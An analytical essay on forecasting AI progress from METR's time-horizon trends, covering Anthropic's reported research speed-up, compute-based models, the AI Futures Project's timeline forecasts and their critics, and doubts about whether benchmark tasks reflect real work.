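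The public evidence for the 80% is weak. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal Slack polls, staff who used Anthropic's best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was twice the figure from a few months earlier. METR gave these answers very little weight because people put little effort into them and because speeding up an employee doesn't speed up the whole company to the same degree. For example, someone who writes code ten times as fast still has to wait for experiments to run.

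Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. In a personal note from July, Kwa (2026), who led METR's original work on time horizons, applied several standard economic models to this figure and concluded that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's effective output. His calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

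METR may have stronger evidence that it can't publish. It wrote a full report of about 100 pages, but says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR considered most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and would help other developers go faster. He accepted that removing them makes METR's work harder to check. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust its judgement on a question its own team disagreed about.

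Anthropic's private estimate was similar. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that METR derived 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. The agreement adds little independent support, because both estimates rest on Anthropic's data. METR's companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), finds it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

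### What the study means for the compute model

If Anthropic's progress really doubled in speed, the simple version of Whitfill and colleagues' model can't easily explain it. With training compute still growing fourfold a year, experiment compute would have to grow about 70-fold a year to double the horizon's growth rate, which no developer could sustain for long. This assumes that when the AECI grows twice as fast, the logarithm of the horizon does too, which roughly matches the past relationship between the public ECI and the horizon.

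The version of the model that includes research staff can capture some of AI's contribution if we treat AI assistance as extra researchers. With Whitfill and colleagues' parameters for OpenAI, algorithmic efficiency eventually scales with research labour to the power of 0.64. The Slack polls, taken literally, imply 12 times as much labour, which would make algorithms $12^{0.64} = 4.9$ times as efficient and the horizon $4.9^{0.454} = 2.1$ times as long. That is about one extra doubling, compared with 1.7 from an extra year of progress at the old rate of one doubling every seven months.

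So even this very generous reading of the polls explains only about 60% of the extra progress. Staff also already used AI a year earlier, so part of the twelvefold gain must have existed by then. Either research depends more on labour than these parameters imply, or causes other than AI contributed more than METR thinks.

One such cause is the training of reasoning models. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, compares the public ECI scores of individual developers. The overall frontier accelerated in 2024 because OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled around the time it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's rate did not change then, but roughly doubled in late 2025. On this reading, each company sped up once, and Anthropic benefited from large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because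 the agents of 2024 weren't good enough.

The public scores for each company are sparse and noisy, so the resemblance between the two breaks could be partly chance. Anthropic could also have sped up for a different reason than OpenAI. But the argument fits METR's finding that other causes mattered a great deal at first, and METR lists an unusually slow start at Anthropic among the reasons its estimate could be too high. It also explains why Epoch AI's line for the whole frontier was still straight in September 2026, since a company that speeds up while behind doesn't move the frontier until it takes the lead.

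These explanations lead to different forecasts. If reasoning training arrived late, Anthropic's trend should continue along a steeper but straight line. A forecaster could refit the compute model with a larger $\gamma$, and a later slowdown in compute growth would still slow progress in proportion. If AI assistance is the main cause and keeps improving, the line should continue to steepen, and compute would matter less. Suppose that, in the earlier example, compute growth halves to twofold a year while AI assistance doubles the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, from 3.5-fold to about 12-fold a year. The horizon would then double about every 5.7 months, faster than before the slowdown.

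Faster research could still run into a shortage of compute for experiments. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it changed its view of possible bottlenecks several times during the study and isn't confident in its assessment.

### One jump and several explanations

It is hard to tell a change of pace from a single good result. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview followed Opus 4.6 by about two months in the spring of 2026. According to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, outside estimates put the model on the existing trend of the public ECI, but it was a visible jump on Anthropic's own index. The two indices use different tests, so a forecaster's conclusion about whether progress had sped up could depend on which index they used.

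Suppose that capability had been rising 15 points a year, and that a new model lands 7.5 points above the line. The table shows how far above the old line later models should be under three explanations:

| Explanation | New model | 6 months later | 12 months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | 7.5 | 0 | 0 |
| One-time jump | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Pace doubled six months before the new model | 7.5 | 15 | 22.5 |

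The new model's score is the same in every row, so only later models can tell the explanations apart.

A larger training run could produce a one-time jump. Mythos belongs to a new family above Opus, which had been Anthropic's largest. The earlier estimate from Meta's Llama models was that a tenfold increase in compute adds about 9 ECI points. If AECI points are about the same size, a training run with roughly seven times the compute implied by the trend would be enough for a jump of 7.5 points. If a larger run caused the jump, models of the older size should have stayed near the old trend line, unless Anthropic trained them on the larger model's outputs.

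Better methods from human researchers could have the same effect, and might keep improving later models. Outsiders can't distinguish the effect of better methods from that of a larger training run without knowing how much compute Anthropic used.

AI assistance probably explains only a small part of the original jump, because Mythos could not have helped much with its own development. *My picture of the present in AI*, written just before Anthropic announced the model, estimates that AI made research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.4 times as fast at the start of 2026 and 1.6 times as fast by the time of writing. Even if all research had been 1.6 times as fast for the three months before Mythos, Anthropic would have gained less than two months of progress, or a little over 2 points. Engineering is only part of research, so the true gain was probably smaller. Todd likewise judged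 that AI made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much.

Given the results from later models, it looks unlikely that the trend jumped once and then continued at its old rate. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's chart in several ways and shows that a jump at Mythos, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also fits the data quite well. METR's line, which has no jump, rises about 29 points a year. If the earlier rate was about 15 points a year, the alternative rises about 25 after the jump. The two forecasts for the next year would then differ by only about 4 points, but AI assistance would explain less of the increase under the alternative, because a larger model could account for the jump.

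### Models that the public trend leaves out

Several of the most informative points on METR's chart represent models that Anthropic has not released. The Indian Express reports that the company finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 between August and September, and Model 4 between September and October. These internal models make it hard to argue that Mythos was a one-time step and that the pace was otherwise unchanged, though according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone looking only at public models could still argue this.

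A growing delay between training and release makes a public trend less steep than the internal one, while a constant delay leaves the slope unchanged because it moves every point by the same amount. If a company waits one month to release a model at the start of a year and four months at the end, its releases over that year cover only nine months of progress. An internal trend of 29 points a year would look like about 22 from outside, and if the company stopped releasing its best models, it would appear to stop improving.

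Adding internal models can introduce the opposite error if the forecaster dates them differently. Suppose public models carry their release dates while internal ones carry the dates on which training ended. If release usually comes two months after training ends and the true trend is 15 points a year, each internal model will appear 2.5 points too high for its date. Since the internal models are all recent, they would make a steady trend seem to speed up.

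An index can also understate how useful an internal model is. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, describes Model 2 as intended only for internal use and 1.5 AECI points ahead of its predecessor, Mythos 5, which is about a month of progress. Yet Model 2 showed a large improvement over Mythos Preview on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. If companies build some models mainly to speed up their own research, those models could affect the future trend far more than their scores suggest.

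Companies can also choose to slow down. Forecasters could not have predicted the training pauses of 2026 from performance trends, because the pauses followed from safety concerns and not from a shortage of compute or ideas. One was the two-week halt to some reinforcement learning that OpenAI announced in August. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to improve its models more slowly, as Scripps News reports. A forecaster who expects companies to act on that call has to model the slowdown as a separate scenario, since neither past scores nor planned spending would reveal it.

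## How far ahead a trend line can be read

To get a date from a trend, a forecaster has to choose how the trend will continue and what level counts as the milestone. Suppose the best model has a 50% time horizon of 40 hours, a working week, and the milestone is 2,000 hours, a working year. Reaching it takes a 50-fold increase, or 5.6 doublings. The milestone is about 20 months away at 3.6 months per doubling, the rate METR reported in November, and about 40 months away at METR's original rate of about seven months.

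The doubling time could also shrink along the way, which would make growth superexponential, meaning faster than exponential. If the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, $n$ doublings take

$$3.6 \times \frac{1-0.9^n}{1-0.9} = 36\,(1-0.9^n)$$

months. For 5.6 doublings this gives about 16 months. However large $n$ becomes, the total never exceeds 36 months, so on this curve the horizon becomes infinite after three years.

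The table shows how much depends on the 10%. It adds a more distant target of 250,000 hours, or 125 working years.

| Change in each successive doubling time | Months to 2,000 hours | Months to 250,000 hours | Months to an infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% shorter | 13 | 17 | 18 |
| 10% shorter | 16 | 26 | 36 |
| No change | 20 | 45 | never |
| 10% longer | 26 | 84 | never |

The slowest curve takes twice as long as the fastest to reach the nearer target, but five times as long to reach the further one. The note for METR by one of its main researchers describes the same problem in the AI Futures Project's model. The model's date for the first AI system that fully automates coding can move from 2028 to 2050 depending on a single parameter, which sets how superexponential future growth will be. Forecasters have little data for estimating that parameter.

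### Whether a horizon can become infinite

A system that did as well as people on tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so if such a system arrives on a definite date, growth must become superexponential before then. The researcher at METR considers this a good argument. The AI Futures Project has also suggested that going from one-month to two-month tasks may require fewer new skills than going from one-day to two-day tasks.

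The main objection is that METR measures whether a system succeeds, not whether it does better than a person. People also fail more often on longer tasks. In METR's original study, they succeeded in only about half of their attempts at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, so a system as good as those people would have a finite 50% horizon. The AI Futures Project acknowledged this when it published its first model. Long tasks may also be harder for AI to learn because there are fewer worked examples of projects that take a year than of projects that take an afternoon.

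Even if the horizon does become infinite one day, the argument can't be used to predict when the acceleration will start or how sharp it will be. The argument also depends partly on the unit of measurement. If AI improves steadily until it matches people on tasks of every length, its horizon in hours has to rise sharply near the end, even though the AI is improving no faster than before. That rise brings a milestone forward only if the forecaster defines the milestone in hours.

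### Four curves through the same data

The measurements so far can't show which curve is right. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* reanalyses the Time Horizon 1.1 data with item response theory, which, unlike METR's method, lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. It fits four curves to the models' estimated ability over time. A straight line corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon and a quadratic to accelerating growth. A power law can bend either way, and a saturating curve levels off at a ceiling.

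All four fit about equally well, even when scored on results left out of the fit. Their average dates for reaching two 50% horizons, with 95% intervals, are:

| Curve | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
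| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

The reanalysis's dates for a one-month horizon are later than the date METR's trend gives for a working month of 167 hours, probably in part because the reanalysis counts all 730 hours of a calendar month. On the straight line, the horizon doubles every 4.3 months, close to METR's own estimate.

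The reanalysis also included a curve that becomes infinite on a particular date. The estimated date barely differed from the starting assumption, so the data contain almost no information about that date.

Kwa replied that METR has measurements back to GPT-2 in 2019. He guessed that only the straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period well. When the reanalysis added the older models, the four curves still fitted about equally well, but the trend had a visible bend that a single smooth curve fitted poorly.

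*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* also claims that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. This claim depends on what an 80% success rate means when tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of success on a task of typical difficulty for its length, but half of the tasks of that length are easier by 3 units of log-odds and half are harder by the same amount. The model succeeds on 99% of the easier tasks and 17% of the harder ones, so its success rate on a randomly chosen task is 58%. If its chance on a task of typical difficulty is 50%, the two halves cancel and the average stays at 50%, so the problem affects 80% horizons but not 50% horizons.

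The reanalysis estimates Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at about 21 minutes for typical tasks and 0.8 minutes for random ones, compared with METR's published figure of about 15 minutes. Kwa disputed the comparison, arguing that METR fits its curve to every attempt at every task of a given length, including hard tasks, so its result should already be close to the figure for random tasks. The reanalysis's author conceded that METR's method does not measure typical tasks, but doubted that it measures random ones either.

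Alex Barry, a statistician who works with METR, built a similar model, also for random tasks, and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent models. He suspects that the reanalysis treats errors in the estimated human times as real differences in difficulty. By his rough count, people had completed only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks, and METR's staff had estimated the times for the rest. The tenfold claim is therefore doubtful. If the claim were right, every horizon would be 3.3 doublings shorter, which would delay an 80% milestone by about 14 months at 4.3 months per doubling.

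### Which horizon counts as the milestone

Forecasters disagree about what time horizon AI would need at least as much as about how the horizon will grow. The AI Futures Project published its first model alongside *AI 2027* to estimate when AI would surpass human coders. Of its two main forecasters, Eli Lifland thought this would take an 80% horizon of about 10 years of work, while the other thought a month and a half would be enough. Their thresholds differ 80-fold, or by 6.3 doublings, which would take 23 months if the horizon doubled every 3.6 months and 44 months if it doubled every seven.

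The AI Futures Project's later milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI system so useful that the leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. On its blog, Lifland writes that he and Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's most bullish forecaster, differ in how they treat work that many people do in parallel. Kokotajlo also thinks an Automated Coder only has to reach "escape velocity", where its horizon grows fast enough to stay ahead of the tasks it needs to do. Lifland says he doesn't fully understand this argument.

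AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, after he cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4–4.5 months and his threshold from three years to one. In a simple extrapolation at the new rate, lowering the threshold alone brings the date forward by six or seven months.

The required horizon also depends on the tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted 50% horizons of years to decades by the end of 2026 on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. The low end, a working year of about 2,000 hours, is about 20 times the 95 hours that METR's recent trend implies for December. A forecaster with a 2,000-hour threshold could conclude that AI has already reached the milestone or that it is more than a year away, depending on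 the tasks measured.

It is unclear what a horizon means at such lengths. METR's tasks are self-contained, while most human projects that last months involve working with others. The note for METR raises the question of whether a system with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project with a manager's usual feedback, or could do the whole job alone. No task in the suite involves back-and-forth with a person, so the measurements can't distinguish between the two.

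Some of these disagreements matter less if growth stays fast. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons are far shorter on real work than on benchmarks, but notes that even a hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings.

### The first AI Futures model and its critics

In the first AI Futures model, each forecaster gave about 40% probability to exponential growth and about 40% to a superexponential curve on which each doubling took 10% less time than the last. The superexponential curve started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months, so the horizon became infinite after $4.5/0.1 = 45$ months.

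In 2025 a computational physicist writing under a pseudonym published a long critique of the model and its code. One objection was that the date when the projected horizon becomes infinite doesn't depend on the starting horizon. The model therefore makes little use of the measurements. Starting from 15 minutes, the curve reaches Lifland's threshold of 10 working years in about 37 months. Starting from 15 nanoseconds takes 36 more doublings but only eight more months.

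The critic also fitted two accelerating curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable parameters. The curves fit almost equally well, but one predicted an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. METR's chart had only 11 models at the time, and the critic thought that was too few to support anything more complex than a plain exponential.

Other objections concerned how the model treated AI's contribution to research. Even its "exponential" curve rose faster than an exponential, because the model assumed that AI would increasingly speed up AI progress. Applied to earlier years, that assumption implied that progress in early 2025 was about 66% faster than in 2022. One of the forecasters had estimated AI's actual contribution to algorithmic progress over roughly that period at only 3% to 30%.

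The team preferred a second method, which began by estimating when AI would reach top human scores on RE-Bench. According to the published description, the team fitted an S-curve to the scores, but the code used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves. Lifland replied that the fit had informed those dates.

The AI Futures Project accepted several corrections, agreed to explain the model more clearly and paid the critic $500. It still thought superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, and challenged others to build a better model. An update that appeared while the critic was finishing the article allowed for uncertainty in the 10% and moved Lifland's dates back by about two years. The project's next model, from December 2025, put full coding automation about three years later than the previous one.

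This exchange did more to weaken confidence in the dates than to show that they were too early. The critic did not offer a rival forecast, and considered AI progress too uncertain to forecast precisely. On this view, plans should work under very different rates of progress.

### Combining a trend with inputs and feedback

The current AI Futures model uses a performance trend to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires. It then uses trends in compute and research staff to project when developers will have that much. In the model, AI takes over more coding tasks as effective compute grows, which speeds up research and makes effective compute grow faster.

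At first, the time horizon was the only trend the project used to set the requirement. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, write that this has "huge weaknesses", because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They added two other measures, the revenue of the leading AI company and coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers at AI companies work with AI's help. Uplift is their favourite. An uplift of 1 means no help, so their simple version assumes that the excess over 1 grows exponentially:

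$$u(t) - 1 = (u_0 - 1)\,2^{t/D}$$

Here $u_0$ is today's uplift and $D$ is the doubling time of the excess. Kokotajlo's central estimates in August 2026 were an uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a threshold of 20. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. On these estimates, uplift would reach the threshold in May 2028.

The choice of milestone matters much less here than with time horizons. Raising the threshold from 20 to 32, the full model's median, adds less than four months. But today's uplift is hard to measure. A METR study estimated it at between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR considered too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic staff reported an average of 4 in a survey. The forecast date is May 2029 if today's uplift is 1.2 and September 2027 if it is 4.

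The full model adds feedback and changes in compute growth. Each forecaster weights the three measures and then adjusts the result by judgement. Brendan Halstead, for example, thought the model was too confident in giving 70% to an Automated Coder by January 2030, and lowered this to 60%. The August forecasts assumed that nobody deliberately slows AI down:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
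|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three forecasters nearly agree on the earliest plausible date, but their 90% dates are up to 40 years apart. With Kokotajlo's parameters, all three measures gave nearly the same date for the Automated Coder, which he took as some reason for confidence. This agreement is limited support, because the three versions share the rest of the model and one person chose the parameters. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters.

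### The November 2026 update

Less than three months later, METR's study of Anthropic led the group to revise its forecasts sharply. Using that study, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI had progressed 1.7 times as fast as the historical rate. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

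The update mainly concerns a more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder. A Superhuman AI Researcher is a system so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. All of the forecasters now expect one in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. Their methods give these dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher:

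| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extending recent progress in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extending staff's own estimates of how much AI helps them | mid-2028 |
| AI Futures model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

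The last method discards every simulated future that doesn't match the new evidence. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May gives a later date, because the speed-up in the remaining runs grows more slowly than in most of the runs that reach 1.7. Filtering is a reasonable way to update a model, but here it relies on runs that were very unlikely under the model. If the model was wrong because it left something out, those runs could match the speed-up for the wrong reasons and give a poor forecast of what follows. Lifland and colleagues list several possible explanations for the error but reach no firm conclusion.

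The agreement among the methods is also weaker evidence than it appears, because they rely heavily on recent data from one company, and METR's range for the speed-up at that company was wide. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and warns that small changes in how fast progress accelerates can shift the dates a lot.

Lifland's forecasts show how unstable such dates are. His first model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but he moved his personal median to 2030 to allow for unknown errors. In August 2026 he thought 2030 had been the better guess. By November his median for the more demanding Superhuman AI Researcher had moved from about 2030 to 2027.

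### Where the curve outweighs the data

The four-curve reanalysis gives a rough measure of how far the data reach. For each milestone, the uncertainty within one curve can be compared with the effect of switching to another:

| Milestone | Width of the straight line's 95% interval | Gap between the straight line and the quadratic |
|---|---|---|
| One-month horizon | 14 months | 10 months |
| 125-year horizon | 28 months | 31 months |

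The curves compared here reach a one-month horizon two to three years after the data end, when the uncertainty within the straight-line fit is still larger than the gap between the curves. They reach a 125-year horizon four to seven years after the data end, when the choice of curve matters slightly more than that uncertainty. The intervals are too narrow because the analysis treats human task times as exact, so the choice of curve may become the larger source of uncertainty later than this comparison suggests. It would become the larger source much sooner if the saturating curve were included, because that curve almost never reaches even one month.

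Forecasts of the horizon on a particular date become unreliable sooner. In the example that starts from 40 hours, a constant doubling time of 3.6 months gives a horizon of 127 hours after six months, and one that shrinks by 10% with each doubling gives 133. After a year the forecasts are about 400 and 580 hours, and after two years about 4,100 and 55,000. METR's error bars have historically been about a factor of two in each direction. The two curves take about 15 months to differ by a factor of two, and the faster one reaches 2,000 hours a month later, so measurements would give little warning of which curve AI was following. Constant doubling times of 3.6 and seven months lead to a twofold difference in less than eight months.

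A trend is most useful for forecasting about a year ahead, and even then the forecaster has to choose between the recent growth rate and the long-run one. Two or three years ahead, it can support a range of dates if the milestone is clearly defined. Beyond that, a precise date mostly reflects the forecaster's assumptions about the curve and the threshold.

One of the AI Futures Project's forecasters expects more data to narrow the range of likely dates on average, but thinks the range could easily widen if progress is slower than expected. The likely dates would then move into later years, when compute and research staff are growing more slowly, which would spread them further apart.

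## Whether test tasks stand for real work

Whether forecasters extrapolate from task performance or project from compute and algorithmic progress, they need test tasks that resemble the work they care about. When METR introduced the time horizon in 2025, it conceded that models couldn't reliably do even fairly low-skilled computer work, such as a remote executive assistant's.

Sceptics claim that tests overstate what AI can do now and that tests overstate how fast it is improving. People often confuse these two claims. If tests overstate current ability by a constant factor, AI reaches each milestone later than forecast, but the rate of improvement is the same. For example, suppose the time horizon on real work is always 32 times shorter than on test tasks, which is a gap of five doublings. At one doubling every 3.6 months, AI would reach each milestone 18 months later than the test trend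 implies.

A growing gap does far more damage. If the horizon on test tasks doubles every $D$ months and the gap doubles every $K$ months, the doubling time $R$ on real work satisfies

$$\frac{1}{R} = \frac{1}{D} - \frac{1}{K}.$$

With $D = 3.6$ and $K = 5$, the horizon on real work doubles about every 13 months, so ten doublings take almost 11 years instead of three.

### Human time as a measure of difficulty

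In *The latest AI scaling graph*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis praise METR's tasks but reject the vertical axis of its chart, arguing that the time a task takes people depends on many things besides its difficulty. People take longer to count the words in a longer passage, yet ordinary software has counted words almost perfectly for decades, while early GPT models failed on passages of a dozen words. Songwriting is also hard to place on the chart, since Bob Dylan wrote some songs in an afternoon and Leonard Cohen worked on "Hallelujah" on and off for five years.

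Marcus and Davis think someone could probably assemble two reasonable sets of word-counting and question-answering tasks on which GPT-4 would score 50%, one averaging 30 seconds of human time and the other 20 minutes. GPT-4's horizon would then be 40 times longer on the second set. A horizon therefore describes a model's performance on a particular set of tasks, so a two-hour horizon would not mean that o3 can do whatever takes a person two hours.

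Differences between test tasks and real work cast less doubt on the trend in time horizons than on the horizons themselves. METR gives successive models largely the same tasks, and the time humans need for those tasks predicts the models' success well. Horizons measured on two sets of tasks could differ greatly and still double at the same rate, though this isn't guaranteed.

Adam Scholl, another critic of the measure, has compared forecasting advanced AI from task-length data to forecasting the Moon landing from Stone Age canoeing records. He doubts that task length measures a single thing. Shovelling can take all day and need little thought, while a short problem may need an idea that nobody has had before. He proposes checking any measure of how well AI systems can pursue goals by whether it also helps describe how people differ in that ability. We don't usually explain the difference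 between an average scientist and a great one by the length of the tasks each can finish.

Defenders of the time horizon have two replies. The first is that AI systems may be limited by different things than people are, so a measure could suit AI systems and still fail Scholl's check. Working memory, for example, explains much of the variation in human ability, but it might explain almost none among minds that all had a huge amount of it. The second is that the trend is an observed regularity and needs no theory behind it. A language model's loss turned out to predict its usefulness on many tasks, though nobody had derived this from first principles.

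That second reply works for predicting horizons on similar tasks. It doesn't help forecast when AI will make scientific discoveries, because no one has observed how the horizon relates to making them. If long test tasks are mostly chains of familiar steps, a model could reach a one-year horizon and still fail at a task that takes a person an afternoon but needs a new idea.

### Who took the tests, and on what tasks

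In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin criticizes the data rather than the concept. He starts with differences METR itself listed between its tasks and real ones. Software scores every task, which rules out most work that calls for value judgements. The agent never has to cooperate or compete with other agents, rarely has to save a limited resource, and can usually recover from a mistake. Its surroundings change only when it changes them. Lee adds that people in real workplaces often don't know at first what needs doing, and may disagree afterwards about whether someone did it well.

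Witkin also found signs that models could have seen many of the tasks. About 34% of HCAST, which supplied most of METR's original tasks longer than a minute, had public solutions. He identified 35 of the 46 HCAST task families that METR used. Eleven of those had public solutions, and another ten had public tasks without public solutions. Leaked tasks could distort the trend in time horizons as well as their level, because only models trained after publication can benefit. When METR used only private tasks, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell by only about three quarters of a doubling, which suggests that the effect is moderate.

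Witkin's harshest criticism concerns the people whose times METR used. He argues that nobody can generalise from them to all software engineers, because METR recruited them mainly through its employees' professional networks and each task had only about three successful attempts on average. He also objects that METR paid them by the hour, which rewarded them for working slowly.

The bonuses he describes partly offset the incentive to work slowly. Anyone who completed a task received a bonus of half their hourly rate times the average time people spent on it, and the fastest person received a second bonus twice as large. On a task averaging four hours, someone earning $75 an hour would get $75 for taking an extra hour but could lose a $300 speed bonus. The extra hour would pay off only if it cut their chance of being fastest by less than 25 percentage points. People who didn't expect to be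 fastest still had a reason to take their time.

Witkin's objection to the sample mostly concerns the level of the time horizon, because a consistent bias in the human times leaves the doubling time unchanged. The bias affects the doubling time only if it differs between short and long tasks, and with three people per task, METR has little data to rule that out.

### Messier tasks

Kwa and colleagues tried to measure how much realism matters by rating their longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether a task involves a novel situation, a limited resource, real-time coordination or a real-world source. Each task scored one point per factor. The average was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, whereas the researchers thought writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

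Models did worse on messier tasks than task length alone would predict. Each additional messiness factor was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower. A model that succeeds on half of the tasks of a given length and average messiness would succeed on about 11% of tasks of the same length with a messiness of 8. If its log-odds of success fall by 0.6 with each doubling of task length, making the task about 11 times as long would lower its success rate by the same amount. If the length of tasks models can complete doubles every 129 days, they would need about 15 months to make up the loss.

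Witkin points out that no model in the original study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, and thinks METR should have made this its main result. This figure fairly describes the models of early 2025, the best of which had a horizon of about an hour or two. But Kwa and colleagues also found that performance improved in much the same way on the messier half as on the tidier half, which is direct evidence about the rate of progress and supports the forecasters.

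The tasks were only mildly messy, however. Even the messiest one scored lower for messiness than the easiest version of writing a research paper. Scholl's objection also remains, since a count of messiness factors doesn't capture the need for an original idea. The messiness scores explained about a quarter of the variation in how far models' performance differed from the prediction based on task length, so other factors accounted for most of the differences between tasks.

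### Other fields and questions of judgement

METR extended the method to other fields later in 2025. Horizons varied widely and were much shorter for operating a computer by sight, but they generally also grew roughly exponentially, at rates that differed between fields. A forecaster can therefore expect growth to continue in a field that METR didn't test, but can't assume that the doubling time for software applies there. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found in 2026 that progress on its cyber tasks was ahead of the earlier trend.

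Most of these comparisons share a weakness because they use tasks whose answers software can check. As Epoch AI cautioned about its own measures, progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, included tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America describes two of them. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the new tasks, said these results didn't surprise him.

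The results are good evidence that the software trend overstates what models can do in research as a whole. They provide little evidence of how fast models are improving, because they come from a single round. Even over several rounds, the score would stay at zero if the models' designs improved but were still useless, as happens with scores on very hard benchmarks. The philosophy task may be more informative in later rounds, since models can approach human performance on it gradually.

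A separate METR experiment used a real research project that has an automatic score. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR compared how much people and AI agents must spend to achieve the same improvement. The "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which they do equally well, with agents the better value on smaller budgets and people on larger ones.

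METR interviewed two leading contributors and estimated that a person needs about 16 hours, or $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. It then gave six models up to $10,000 per run to improve on a record from March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%. The longest expenditure horizon was $3,300, or about 22 hours of human work at METR's assumed wage of $150 an hour.

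The estimates of human effort and of the agents' gains are rough, and they come from one project. Still, 22 hours is in the same range as the horizons METR measures for leading models on test tasks, even though the volunteers had already made the easiest improvements. Together with the useless evaluation designs, this suggests that current models' performance depends more on whether a result can be checked automatically than on whether the task is real.

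### OpenAI's records of delegated research

OpenAI has published a much larger sample of real work, drawn from the tasks its research staff give to coding agents. *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026) covers January to July, and a follow-up with the same title (November 18) extends the series to October.

An AI classifier estimated how long the task in each session would take a person and assessed whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI's September chart left out tasks with uncertain outcomes and data points based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. Success rates rose at several levels of difficulty, but over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one human intervention.

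The November figures count only success without intervention:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Counting successes that needed help makes a large difference. If half of all successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks needed help, an unaided success rate of 13% would correspond to a total success rate of 26%. OpenAI changed its methods between the two posts, though, so the figures can't be combined exactly.

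Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. The table shows OpenAI's estimates for August to October, including two from the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026):

| Kind of work | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
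| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
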